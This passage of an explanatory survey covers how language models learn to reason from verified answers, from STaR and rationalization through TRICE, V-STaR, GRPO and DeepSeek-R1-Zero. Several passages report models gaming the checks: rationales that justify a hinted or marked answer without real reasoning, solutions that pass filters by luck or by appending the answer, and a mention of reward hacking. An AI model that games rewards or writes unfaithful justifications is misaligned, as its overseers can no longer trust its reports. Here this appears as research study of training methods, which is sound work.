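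The benefit depended on the training data. When samples contained nearly all the variables, listing some of them first was no better than answering directly. When the neighbourhoods came from a different network, so that variables appeared together without influencing each other much, the model never learned reliable connections to chain together. For related pairs that appeared together in the local samples, direct estimates were already almost perfect. Reasoning also needed less training data. A model trained on local samples and allowed to list variables got close to the true probabilities after about 120 million tokens. A model that answered directly needed over three times as much training on complete samples to become as accurate, even though those samples included the pairs in question.

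This experiment is the most encouraging of these results for learning to reason from ordinary text, because nobody labelled the useful steps. But the training samples were lists of variables and values, so the model had already been trained to write the kind of text it used as reasoning. Real documents often skip steps that a reader needs, and they describe a world far more complicated than 100 yes-or-no variables.

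### Why a perfect language model would gain nothing

In *Quiet-STaR*, Zelikman and colleagues remark that, in principle, thoughts give no advantage over an optimal language model. A model generates a thought $r$ from the text so far, $x_{<t}$, so the thought contains no new evidence about what comes next. If $p^*$ is the true distribution of the text, then on average

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log p_\theta(x_{\ge t} \mid x_{<t}, r)\big] \le \mathbb{E}\big[\log p^*(x_{\ge t} \mid x_{<t})\big].$$

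An optimal model reaches the right-hand side without any thoughts, so no thought can improve its predictions.

"Optimal" here means with unlimited computation and training. If a text lists a thousand cup shuffles and then reveals where the ball is, the list determines the answer, so an optimal model would predict it with certainty. A real transformer may have too few layers to work it out in one pass. It may also not have learned a rule that it could in principle compute, or never have seen the relevant facts together. In each case its direct prediction falls short of $p^*$, and a thought can make up part of the difference. Zelikman and colleagues cite Prystawski and colleagues for one explanation of why thoughts help.

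### Finding the steps without labels

None of this guarantees that a model rewarded only for correct answers will discover useful steps. *Provable Benefit of Curriculum in Transformer Tree-Reasoning Post-Training* (2025) points out that in parity problems, a chain that uses a wrong position still ends in the correct bit half the time, so the reward often reinforces bad reasoning.

Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026), in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, worked out when such a reward points in the right direction. In their simplified setting, the model already has a set of skills and has to learn which one to use at each step. What matters is the task-advantage ratio,

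$$\rho = \frac{\Pr[\text{correct answer} \mid \text{the model uses this skill at this step}]}{\Pr[\text{correct answer} \mid \text{it uses a different one}]}.$$

Training makes a choice more likely if its ratio is above 1 and less likely if it is below 1. Suppose a model solving parity picks positions at random. While the other choices are still random, one right choice barely changes the chance of a correct answer, so its ratio is almost exactly 1 and the model learns almost nothing from it. If every other choice is already right, the last right choice raises the chance of a correct answer from one half to 1, so its ratio is 2.

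If the right skills have a clear enough advantage, the number of training rounds needed grows only with the square of the chain's length. But that advantage depends on the model as well as the problem. Barzilai and colleagues proved that with a poor base model, training can settle on the wrong steps even for very simple tasks, because the right steps too rarely lead to a correct answer.

Easy examples can provide the missing signal. In *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026) studied a task similar to the loops, in which a model gets two separate chains of points and a starting point, and must name the last point of the chain containing that starting point. They proved that a one-layer transformer rewarded only for its final answer learns to follow the chain one point at a time, provided that enough training examples start near the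 end of a chain. It then also handles chains longer than those it trained on. Without enough of these short examples, its behaviour hardly changes even after exponentially many updates.

This helps reconcile the result with Abbe and colleagues' theorem about unlabelled scratchpads. The marked points in that theorem's setting were always far apart, so the training data contained no short cases from which a model could learn the basic step. Ran-Milo and colleagues also found that easy examples mattered when they trained Qwen language models on mathematics problems. Their proof, however, covers only a much simpler network that starts with a slight ability to take the right step.

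If a dataset has no easy examples, worked solutions can supply them. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) describes a parity task where ordinary reinforcement learning and supervised training on a small dataset both fail. The successful method shows the model most of a correct solution, rewards it for finishing the rest, and gradually shows it less. At first the model only has to find the last step, so one correct choice earns the reward.

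## How can a model teach itself to reason from answers alone?

Many questions have a known answer but no written solution. In 2022, Zelikman and colleagues proposed letting the model write the missing solutions. Their method, STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner), needs a large set of questions with answers and about ten example rationales. The model attempts the questions and is then trained on the attempts that reach the right answer.

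### The loop

Each round of STaR has four steps:

1. The model reads the example rationales and then a new question, and writes a rationale and an answer. It always picks its most probable next token, so it makes one attempt per question.
2. A program compares the answer with the known one and throws the attempt away if they differ.
3. An optimiser fine-tunes the original pretrained model on the remaining questions, rationales and answers, using the ordinary next-token loss.
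4. The fine-tuned model takes over the writing of rationales, and the next round begins.

If the model writes "23 − 20 = 3, 3 + 6 = 9" for the apple problem, that text goes into the training set. If it writes "23 + 6 = 29", it doesn't. In symbols, with $M$ for the original model and $\hat r_i$ and $\hat y_i$ for the rationale and answer that the latest model $M_{n-1}$ writes for question $x_i$, round $n$ is

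$$\mathcal{D}_n = \{(x_i, \hat r_i, y_i) : \hat y_i = y_i\}, \qquad M_n = \text{train}(M, \mathcal{D}_n).$$

Zelikman and colleagues restart training from $M$ every round to avoid overfitting, so progress carries over only through the data. A better model solves more questions, so the next training set is larger and contains harder problems. The rounds continue until accuracy stops rising.

Nobody checks the rationales themselves. The method assumes that rationales ending in the right answer are better on average than those that don't. Filtering them by their final answers acts much like the 0-or-1 reward in the policy gradient.

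### Working backwards from the answer

Questions that the model gets wrong would otherwise contribute nothing to training, so Zelikman and colleagues added a step called rationalization, in which the model sees the correct answer and writes a rationale that leads to it.

One example question in STaR asks where you put your grapes just before checking out. The options are a mouth, a grocery cart, a supermarket, a fruit basket and a fruit market. The rationalization prompt marks "grocery cart" with the word "CORRECT", and the example rationale explains that the answer should be a place that holds groceries before checkout. After several such examples, the model gets a question it has failed, with the right option marked, and writes a rationale in the same style. If its final answer is correct, the rationale is added to the training set.

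The training example leaves out the mark on the correct option. It contains the plain question, the rationale and the answer, as if the model had reasoned unaided. There are no marks at test time, and a model trained with them could learn to copy the marked option without reasoning. This happened when Zelikman and colleagues left some marks in the training data to keep the model good at rationalizing. One question asked where Billy might have been while he waited for his wife to arrive from France. The model wrote that people wait for flights at an airport, but then chose the train station, which was the marked option.

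Bayes' rule shows why a hint could help so much:

$$p(r \mid x, y) = \frac{p(r \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, r)}{p(y \mid x)}.$$

Even if only one in a thousand of the model's rationales leads to the right answer, almost every rationale sampled from the distribution on the left would lead to it, because that distribution is conditioned on the answer $y$. But a prompt with a hint only approximates that distribution. The model generates a likely continuation of the prompt, which can be a justification it would never have used to find the answer.

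### What GPT-J learned

Zelikman and colleagues tested STaR on the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, starting with addition. The sums had one to five digits, and the rationales used the scratchpad format of Nye and colleagues. After one round with rationalization, accuracy on two-digit sums rose from under 1% to 32%. After 16 rounds, overall accuracy was 89.5%, compared with 76.3% for a model trained on 10,000 sums without working. (STaR had more questions to draw on, since each round took 10,000 from a pool of 50,000.)

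Without rationalization, the model learned to add numbers of one length at a time and did badly on each length until it could add numbers one digit shorter. With rationalization, it improved on several lengths at once. In a further experiment, Zelikman and colleagues added longer sums partway through training, and the model then solved many nine- and ten-digit sums, which it had never seen.

The other two tests were CommonsenseQA and GSM8K:

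| GPT-J | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Example rationales in the prompt, no training | 36.6% | 3.1% |
| Fine-tuned on answers only | 60.0% | 5.8% |
| STaR without rationalization | 68.8% | 10.1% |
| STaR with rationalization | 72.5% | 10.7% |

On CommonsenseQA, GPT-J trained with STaR nearly matched the 73.0% scored by GPT-3, a model about thirty times larger that had been fine-tuned on answers. The rationales also seem to have improved. For questions that GPT-J got right both before and after STaR, crowdworkers were 30% more likely to rank the rationale generated after training higher.

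The CommonsenseQA result, however, depends on keeping the example rationales before each question during fine-tuning, as was done for the scores in the table. When the examples were left out, STaR scored 60.9% without rationalization, hardly better than training on answers alone, and 69.9% with it. Rationalization therefore added nine points without the examples and less than four with them.

Showing the model the correct answer as a hint added almost nothing on GSM8K, supplying rationales for only 0.5% of the training questions, or about 40 problems. Hints may have been less useful there because a bare number gives little indication of which calculations produce it, while a marked option such as "grocery cart" gives the model a conclusion to justify.

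### Lucky guesses

A model that picks at random among five options is right 20% of the time, whatever it writes beforehand. Suppose that a model truly solves 30% of the questions in a set and guesses on the other 70%. It guesses right on 14% of all questions, so the filter keeps 44%. Of the rationales that it keeps, 14/44, or about 32%, are followed by a lucky guess. In general, if the model solves a share $s$ and its guesses are right with probability $g$,

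$$\text{lucky share of the kept set} = \frac{(1-s)\,g}{s + (1-s)\,g}.$$

The lucky share rises to 54% with yes-or-no questions, where $g$ is 0.5, and is close to zero with GSM8K, where the answer can be any number. If GPT-J's 36.6% accuracy on CommonsenseQA came from a mixture of real solutions and random guesses, about 43% of the rationales in its first kept batch reached the right answer by luck.

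The loop can still make progress because the filter raises the share of good rationales. In the first example, only 30% of the rationales the model wrote were good, but 68% of those it trains on are. However, the bad rationales that pass the filter by luck all come from questions the model can't solve, so on those questions it trains only on bad rationales.

More attempts per question can make this worse. If the model in the example tries each question ten times and the filter keeps one success per question, guessing produces at least one right answer on 89% of the questions the model can't solve. About two thirds of the kept rationales then reach the right answer by luck.

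Zelikman and colleagues tried sampling more often and at a higher temperature, which makes the model more likely to choose less probable tokens. They hoped this would replace rationalization, but the resulting models were consistently worse than those trained by STaR without rationalization. The decline was clearest in arithmetic, where the scratchpads gradually turned into nonsense. Zelikman and colleagues attribute this to the same kind of contamination, because even without a few options to guess from, a higher temperature made it much more likely that a faulty scratchpad would end in the right sum.

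Sampling isn't always harmful, though. In *Beyond Human Data*, Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) sampled many solutions per problem from Google's much larger PaLM 2 models, and the loop improved the models' results on competition mathematics and programming. Answers to such problems are hard to guess, and a stronger model probably writes fewer faulty solutions.

### When can the loop start?

Some models are too weak for STaR to improve. GPT-2, for example, could not start the loop even on addition. Whether the loop can start depends on the task as well as the model. *AdaSTaR* (Koh, Oh and colleagues, 2025) tested several versions of the loop on newer models with about 3 billion parameters. No version improved Llama 3.2 on GSM8K, while Qwen 2.5 reached 76.0% with ordinary STaR.

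Zelikman and colleagues put the condition roughly: the model must do better than chance before training starts. Chang, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *RL-STaR*, made this precise for a simplified loop without rationalization. Each chain has a fixed number of steps, and each step has $M$ possible results, one of which is right. The model's skill at step $n$ is a number $\delta_n$ between 0 (random guessing) and 1 (always right), and its chance of getting that step right is

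$$\frac{1 + (M-1)\,\delta_n}{M}.$$

In the simplest case, a chain has two steps with two possible results each, and two wrong steps cancel out to give the right answer. Suppose the model gets each step right 60% of the time. Both steps are right in 36% of its chains and both are wrong in 16%. The filter keeps these 52%. Among the kept chains, 36/52, or 69%, have the right steps. If the next model reproduces these proportions, it gets each step right 69% of the time, and the following rounds bring it to 84%, 96% and 99.8%. Faulty chains become rarer, even though the model is never told which steps are wrong, because a chain with an error passes the filter only if both steps are wrong.

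Now suppose that the model gets the first step right 60% of the time and can only guess at the second. Both steps are right in 30% of the chains and both are wrong in 20%, so 60% of the kept chains have the right second step. Training on the kept chains therefore makes the second step more accurate, and from then on both steps improve. If the model guesses at both steps, chains with two right steps and chains with two wrong steps are kept equally often, and nothing changes.

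Chang and colleagues proved that the same pattern holds for longer chains. If the model is better than chance at every step, or at every step except one, it converges on perfect reasoning. If it is at chance on two or more steps, training leaves it unchanged. They tested this by training GPT-2 and two newer small models on toy tasks such as converting three-bit numbers to binary, and the results roughly followed the predicted curves. With two steps at chance, accuracy never approached its maximum. The model still improved at the other steps, which the theory doesn't predict. It did so because it exaggerated the most common patterns in its training data instead of copying their exact frequencies.

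The proof assumes that the model sees only the previous step when it writes the next one. If it can also see the question, it can learn to write the right answer to a training question whatever the previous step says. Every chain then passes the filter, so the filter never removes the wrong steps. Chang and colleagues worked through this case and argue that real models come close enough to the assumption because they rely mostly on the last few steps. But a transformer can always look back at the question, so the surviving rationales have to be tested separately for soundness.

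### Easy questions crowd out hard ones

Even when the loop works, most of the effort goes to questions the model can already answer. Koh and colleagues found that over ten rounds on a set of school science problems, hard questions entered the training data once or twice and easy ones 10 to 13 times. The imbalance also persisted. On average across six datasets, 91% of the questions in the most-trained quarter were still there three rounds later.

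Choosing more hard questions, the obvious remedy, brought in more faulty reasoning. Koh and colleagues used GPT-4o to check the kept rationales and found on average 9% more flawed ones when they favoured hard questions. In one problem, a mailman has 24 pieces of junk mail for a block of six houses. The model misread this as six blocks but still got the right answer, 4, by dividing 24 by 6.

Koh and colleagues' method, AdaSTaR, picks the questions that have gone longest without an attempt and, among those, the ones the model solved least often. It also returns to easier questions more often while the model is still weak. AdaSTaR matched or beat every other version of the loop on all six datasets and used 59% less computation on average than the most accurate alternative. Koh and colleagues used a single random seed, so small differences in accuracy may be due to chance.

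Koh and colleagues also questioned restarting from the original model. Continuing from the latest model instead raised average accuracy from 73.6% to 79.0%. The gains were modest on most datasets, but on CLadder, a set of yes-or-no questions about cause and effect, accuracy rose from 53.4%, near chance, to 94.2%. So a high rate of lucky guesses doesn't always prevent the loop from working. However, Singh and colleagues found that restarting gave similar results to continuing on the training task and much better results on other tasks, where Koh and colleagues did not measure performance.

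### What later work kept

Self-training for reasoning still relies mainly on sampling, filtering and fine-tuning, according to the survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), but researchers have changed what they filter. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (Xiang, Snell and colleagues, 2025) proposed training on the whole record of a search that ends in a correct solution, including its dead ends. In *Recursive Self-Improvement via On-Policy Distillation for Reasoning* (2026), the model rewrites its own solutions, and only rewrites that are shorter and still correct become training data.

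Rationalization has worked less well. Singh and colleagues left it out because, in early tests, it produced many more solutions with the right answer but wrong reasoning. Koh and colleagues turned it off for mathematics because it lowered accuracy. *Cybersecurity Detection Classification with Reasoning-enabled Language Models* (2026) reports that the model often wrote that the answer was provided and was therefore correct. Removing the hint from the question doesn't help if the rationale mentions it, so the researchers wrote a more detailed prompt and had a language model discard any rationale that didn't read like independent analysis.

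The plain loop does not help everywhere, either. In *Through the Lens of Contrast* (2026), STaR training changed a vision-language model's scores on six benchmarks by amounts ranging from −4.2 to +3.0 points, and the average fell by 0.1.

### Does training only on successes make a model overconfident?

A model trained by STaR never sees a failed attempt labelled as a failure. Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *EPICAR*, argue that this damages its calibration, which is the match between how confident it is and how often it is right. They ran three rounds of STaR on competition mathematics problems, asked each model whether its own answers were correct, and took the probability of "yes" as its confidence. They then sorted the answers into groups by confidence and calculated the expected calibration error,

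$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big|,$$

where $B_m$ is a group of answers, $N$ is the total number of answers, and acc and conf are the group's average accuracy and confidence. If a model is 90% confident in every answer and gets 60% right, the error is 0.3.

| Model | Accuracy before and after STaR | Calibration error before and after |
|---|---|---|
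| Qwen-3-1.7B | 41.4% → 38.2% | 0.101 → 0.124 |
| Qwen-3-4B | 40.7% → 43.2% | 0.093 → 0.273 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 45.9% → 49.5% | 0.196 → 0.179 |
| Llama-3-8B | 13.3% → 13.5% | 0.496 → 0.494 |

STaR's effect on calibration was mixed in Yeom and colleagues' results, although they describe the harm as consistent. Calibration error nearly tripled for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model but fell slightly for the larger one. On GSM8K, which the smaller model had not trained on, STaR reduced its calibration error from 0.364 to 0.099.

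Their remedy is to keep the failed attempts. The model still learns to write solutions only from the successful attempts, but it also learns to judge both kinds, answering "yes" when the answer is right and "no" when it is wrong. This lowered the 4-billion-parameter model's calibration error on the competition problems to 0.137, with about the same accuracy as under STaR. The smallest Qwen model was more accurate than under STaR, but its calibration error rose to 0.297.

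## How did filtering by correct answers become reinforcement learning?

In 2022 Zelikman and colleagues noted that STaR's filter, which keeps only reasoning that leads to correct answers, approximates a policy gradient. Later researchers made the approximation more exact and found uses for the wrong answers. By 2025 the loop of generating answers and training on them had become the reinforcement learning used to train current reasoning models.

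### The rationale as a hidden variable

A set of questions and answers records $x$ and $y$ but not the rationale $r$ that should connect them. Statisticians call such a missing quantity a latent variable, and they handle it by adding up over every value it could take:

$$p_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_r p_\theta(r \mid x)\, p_\theta(y \mid x, r).$$

Each term is the chance that the model writes a particular rationale, times the chance that it then gives the right answer.

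For one question, the whole sum equals the average reward $J$. Its slope follows from a single identity. Since $\nabla \log p = \nabla p / p$, we can write $\nabla p = p\, \nabla \log p$, and therefore

$$\nabla p_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_r p_\theta(r, y \mid x)\, \nabla \log p_\theta(r, y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{\hat r, \hat y}\big[\mathbb{1}(\hat y = y)\, \nabla \log p_\theta(\hat r, \hat y \mid x)\big].$$

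The sum in the middle covers only rationales followed by the right answer. The expression on the right is the policy gradient, which multiplies the term for each wrong attempt by zero and so removes it, as STaR's filter does. Each correct attempt contributes the same gradient as it would in fine-tuning.

STaR takes two shortcuts. It makes only one attempt per question, which reduces noise but limits which rationales it can find. It also takes many training steps on the same batch of rationales, although the formula is exact only for the model that generated them.

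### Why hard questions count for so little

Instead of the average chance of success, one could maximise the average logarithm of that chance. By the same identity,

$$\nabla \log p_\theta(y \mid x) = \frac{\nabla p_\theta(y \mid x)}{p_\theta(y \mid x)}.$$

For a single question, the gradient of the model's chance of success and the gradient of that chance's logarithm point in the same direction. Across a dataset they differ, because the logarithm's gradient is divided by the chance of success, which gives more weight to questions the model rarely solves. If the model solves one question half the time and another 1% of the time, taking the logarithm doubles the first question's gradient and multiplies the second's by 100.

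In *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference* (2023), Phan, Hoffman and colleagues pointed out that STaR uses the version without the division. Hard questions then contribute little to each update, and the model may stop learning to solve them. This probably partly explains why easy questions dominated the training data that Koh and colleagues examined.

### An example with three rationales

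Suppose that a model can write only three rationales for a question:

| Rationale | Chance of writing it | Chance it leads to the right answer | Product | Share of all right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.39 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.47 |

The products add up to 0.38, the marginal likelihood. Dividing each product by 0.38 gives the last column, the posterior probability of each rationale given a right answer. The model writes C least often, yet C accounts for nearly half of its right answers. If training made the model write the three rationales in their posterior proportions, and each rationale's chance of success stayed the same, the model would be right 64% of the time. Another round would raise that to 76%.

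It may seem simpler to let the model write rationales as it likes and raise the average log-probability of the right answer. But that average is

$$0.5 \log 0.1 + 0.3 \log 0.5 + 0.2 \log 0.9 \approx -1.38,$$

while the logarithm of the marginal is $\log 0.38 \approx -0.97$. The average of a logarithm can never exceed the logarithm of the average, a fact known as Jensen's inequality. Here the gap comes mostly from A, which the logarithm punishes severely even though the model does reasonably well overall.

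The gap closes if we average over a better-chosen distribution $q$ of rationales and subtract a penalty for how far $q$ is from what the model really writes:

$$\log p_\theta(y \mid x) \ge \mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\log p_\theta(y \mid x, r)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(r)\,\|\,p_\theta(r \mid x)\big).$$

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures that distance. If $q$ is the model's own distribution, the penalty is zero and the right side is −1.38. If $q$ is the posterior, the first term is −0.63 and the penalty is 0.34, so the right side is −0.97, which equals the left side.

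Expectation-maximisation is a standard algorithm for problems with hidden variables. It alternates between setting $q$ to the posterior under the current model and updating the model to raise the right-hand side. STaR approximates these steps by keeping rationales that lead to the correct answer and fine-tuning the model to make them more probable.

### TRICE: keeping a rationale for every question

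Phan and colleagues at Google designed TRICE to follow the log-likelihood more closely. It stores one rationale per training question, which the model first writes with the correct answer as a hint. At each step the model writes a new rationale without the hint, which replaces the stored one if it leads to the right answer. The optimiser trains on the stored rationale as long as it is correct, so a hard question stays in the training data even when the latest attempt fails.

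This is a form of Markov-chain Monte Carlo, a family of methods that use a long series of small random updates to sample from a distribution that is too hard to sample directly. If the model solves a question 1% of the time, the stored rationale for that question changes about once in a hundred attempts, so rationales for hard questions can become stale.

TRICE also learns from failures. It weights updates using $\beta$, the model's current success rate, estimated from other questions in the batch. A new rationale that succeeds gets a weight of $1 - \beta$. When a new rationale fails, the optimiser makes the stored one more probable, at full weight, and the failed one less probable, at weight $\beta$. The subtracted $\beta$ term averages to zero, so it makes the gradient estimates less noisy without changing the average direction of training. Once the model is right 90% of the time, a failure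 changes it much more than another success does.

The researchers tested TRICE on PaLM 2-M, a medium-sized Google model. They kept its weights fixed and trained a "soft prompt", a series of adjustable vectors placed before the question. The tests included BIG-Bench Hard, a set of tasks chosen because earlier models did worse than people on them.

| Training method | BIG-Bench Hard | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
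| Answers only | 70.4% | 19.4% |
| STaR | 62.0% | 53.5% |
| Four samples per question, keeping the correct ones | 64.6% | 77.9% |
| TRICE without learning from failures | 67.8% | 72.8% |
| TRICE | 72.8% | 74.7% |

TRICE found a rationale that led to the correct answer for 98.8% of the GSM8K training questions, compared with 80.2% for STaR. On the BIG-Bench tasks, most of which had only 150 training examples, STaR memorised its rationales and repeated them in the next round. But sampling several rationales beat TRICE on GSM8K, so storing rationales did not clearly justify the added complexity there.

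Phan and colleagues also tried to train a second model to write rationales from the question and the correct answer. In some runs it learned to write nothing. In others it wrote what the first model would have written, including the mistakes, and then added the correct answer at the end. In one such run, the KL divergence between the two models' distributions was 0.61 up to the final answer and 42.5 in the answer itself. Such a rationale passes the filter but teaches the model nothing about the reasoning.

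### ReST-EM: many samples, with a cap

Singh and colleagues kept the expectation-maximisation view but went back to plain sampling. Their method, ReST-EM, runs the STaR loop on MATH, a dataset of competition mathematics problems, sampling 32 solutions per problem and keeping at most ten correct ones. This cap partly corrects the weighting problem. A problem with 30 correct solutions counts five times as much as one with two, instead of 15 times.

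On MATH, accuracy rose by 5.9 percentage points for a small PaLM 2 model and 6.3 points for a large one. Gains were similar on APPS, a set of programming problems, but a second round made those results worse, probably because the model overfitted to the 2,342 training problems. Repeating the loop did help on MATH, where three rounds reached 41.9%, compared with 40.3% for a single round with three times as many solutions per problem.

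Singh and colleagues also found that training on the model's own solutions worked better than training on human ones, using one solution to each of about 5,000 MATH questions. They suggest that this is because model-written solutions are closer to what the model would produce anyway, and Phan and colleagues had a similar idea about why TRICE beat training on human rationales. A person's solution contains many choices of wording, and with the ordinary loss, much of the training goes toward imitating them.

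### V-STaR: a use for wrong solutions

Hosseini, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *V-STaR*, used the wrong solutions to train a second model, called a verifier. The first model, the generator, learns from correct solutions much as in ReST-EM, with 16 samples per question in each of three rounds. The verifier learns from pairs of solutions to the same question, one right ($s^+$) and one wrong ($s^-$), by minimising

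$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{V(s^+ \mid x)}{G(s^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{V(s^- \mid x)}{G(s^- \mid x)}\right).$$

Here $V$ is the verifier, $G$ is a fixed reference model, $\beta$ is a constant that controls how far $V$ moves from $G$, and $\sigma$ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the verifier assigns more probability to the right solution and less to the wrong one, relative to the reference. This method of learning from pairs is called direct preference optimisation. At test time, the generator writes 64 solutions and the verifier picks one.

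With Llama 2 models, V-STaR improved accuracy by 6 to 17 points in mathematics and 4 to 12 in programming over the STaR-style loop and an earlier kind of verifier. The comparison with the loop somewhat overstates V-STaR's advantage, because the loop was tested with a single attempt per problem, while V-STaR selected from many. Majority voting, which also uses many attempts, did worse than V-STaR on GSM8K, so the verifier contributed to the improvement.

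The wrong solutions helped much more with choosing between rationales than with writing them. Hosseini and colleagues also used the verifier to choose the generator's training data on the MBPP programming problems, but this produced no substantial gain. When they used the verifier itself to write solutions, its solutions got worse after a small number of updates.

### Comparing each attempt with its group

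Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards still bases the reward on an automatic check, such as a match with the known answer or a set of tests for a program. It differs from STaR mainly in two ways. The model makes new attempts after every small update, whereas STaR works through a whole dataset first. Failures also change the model that writes the rationales, because each update makes wrong attempts less likely as well as making right ones more likely.

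Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, is a widely used algorithm for this. The model makes $G$ attempts at the same question, which receive rewards $R_1, \dots, R_G$. Tan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From P(y|x) to P(y)*, give the advantage of attempt $i$ as

$$\hat A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}.$$

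If two of eight attempts at the apple problem are right, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right attempt then has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58, and every token in an attempt gets that attempt's advantage. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the question has no effect on training. An older algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), trains another network to predict the reward and compares the actual reward with that prediction. GRPO compares it with the mean reward of the group instead, so it doesn't need the extra network.

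In the version that Tan and colleagues use, training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{\sum_i |o_i|} \sum_{i} \sum_{t} \min\big(\rho_{i,t}\, \hat A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t}, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\, \hat A_i\big)\right],$$

where $o_i$ is the text of attempt $i$, $|o_i|$ its length, and $\rho_{i,t}$ the current probability of its token $t$ divided by the probability when the model wrote it. The clipping deals with the problem of taking several steps on the same batch. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, a token in a successful attempt gets no further push once its probability has risen by 20%, and a token in a failed attempt gets none once its probability has fallen by 20%.

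GRPO also changes how much hard questions count. Suppose that the model solves a question with probability $p$ and makes very many attempts. The mean reward is then $p$ and the standard deviation $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. Before any clipping, the average gradient is $\nabla p / \sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which we can compare with the other two objectives:

| Chance of a right answer | Weight on $\nabla p$, average reward | Weight, log-likelihood | Weight, GRPO |
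|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 100 | 10 |
| 50% | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 99% | 1 | 1 | 10 |

GRPO gives hard questions more weight than the filter does, but less than the log-likelihood does. Unlike the log-likelihood, it also gives extra weight to questions that the model nearly always solves. In practice, GRPO uses a small group of attempts per question. If the model solves a question 1% of the time, a group of eight attempts will contain no success 92% of the time, so the larger weight on hard questions rarely has any effect.

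### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

STaR needed about ten example rationales to start. In January 2025, DeepSeek showed that a strong enough base model needs none. It applied GRPO directly to DeepSeek-V3-Base, a 671-billion-parameter model, and called the result DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

According to *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025), the reward had two parts. One was for a correct answer, and the other was for putting the reasoning between a pair of markers. A template instructed the model to reason before answering but did not show it how. DeepSeek avoided using a neural network to judge the answers because its researchers had found that such a judge may suffer from reward hacking in large-scale training, according to a passage quoted in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026). Reward hacking here means that the model may learn to score well without solving the problem.

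*Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) reports that accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a competition for American high-school students, rose from 15.6% before training to 71.0% after it. Taking the most common answer from many attempts raised the score to 86.7%. Nature Asia's summary of the version published in *Nature* later that year gives a score of 77.9% on a mathematics benchmark.

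The responses also grew longer during training. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) describes how the model began to reconsider what it had written, often with phrases such as "wait" or "alternatively". The reward was not based on length or reconsidering, so both must have increased because attempts with more of them scored better or because of a side effect of the algorithm. The first explanation fits the theory that longer chains let a transformer do more serial computation. But the original form of GRPO divides each attempt's contribution by its length, so a long wrong attempt receives a smaller penalty per token than a short one. Some of the growth may therefore have had little to do with better reasoning.

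R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed languages. To train the finished model, R1, DeepSeek alternated reinforcement learning with supervised training, including a stage with about 600,000 reasoning samples and 200,000 others. It then fine-tuned smaller models on these 800,000 samples, a process called distillation. This worked better than applying the same reinforcement learning directly to a small model.

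### Does the training create reasoning or sharpen it?

R1-Zero's score on the AIME more than quadrupled, but this alone does not tell us whether the model learned to solve new problems or became more reliable at problems it could already solve now and then. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to separate the two with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If its chance on a single attempt is $p$, then for that problem

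$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1 - p)^k.$$

Suppose a base model solves each of ten problems 5% of the time. After training, it solves eight of them 90% of the time and never solves the other two. Its pass@1 has risen from 5% to 72%. With 256 attempts at each problem, however, the base model almost certainly solves all ten, while the trained model solves only eight.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in almost all their tests, which covered mathematics, programming and visual problems, and models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The trained models scored higher at small $k$, but the base models overtook them when $k$ reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model scored about nine points higher at $k = 128$. In one run they tracked closely, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. Six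 reinforcement learning algorithms gave similar results.

A large $k$ also gives a model many chances to guess. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the chains of thought for the hardest problems. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one valid chain for 24 of the 25 hard problems it solved. On the AIME, it had at least one for five of the six problems they could judge. The base model's successes were therefore mostly not lucky guesses, though the samples are small. A further analysis found that the base model was also likely to write the trained models' answers, but it used only two AIME problems.

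Training does not always reduce coverage. Singh and colleagues found that ReST-EM improved PaLM 2's pass@k at every $k$ they tried, usually most at $k = 1$. Their method caps the number of solutions per problem and starts again from the base model in each round, which should both help preserve variety. Yue and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 also did better than its base model at every $k$, which suggests that it had learned something from R1 that it could not find by itself.

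### Habits that were there before

Other evidence suggests that the gains depend on the base model. Gandhi and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, gave two models of the same size, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.2, identical reinforcement learning on Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. Qwen improved far more. It already checked its work and backtracked before this training, while Llama rarely did. After a little fine-tuning on examples of these habits, Llama caught up, even when the examples reached wrong answers, so it had needed the habits rather than correct solutions.

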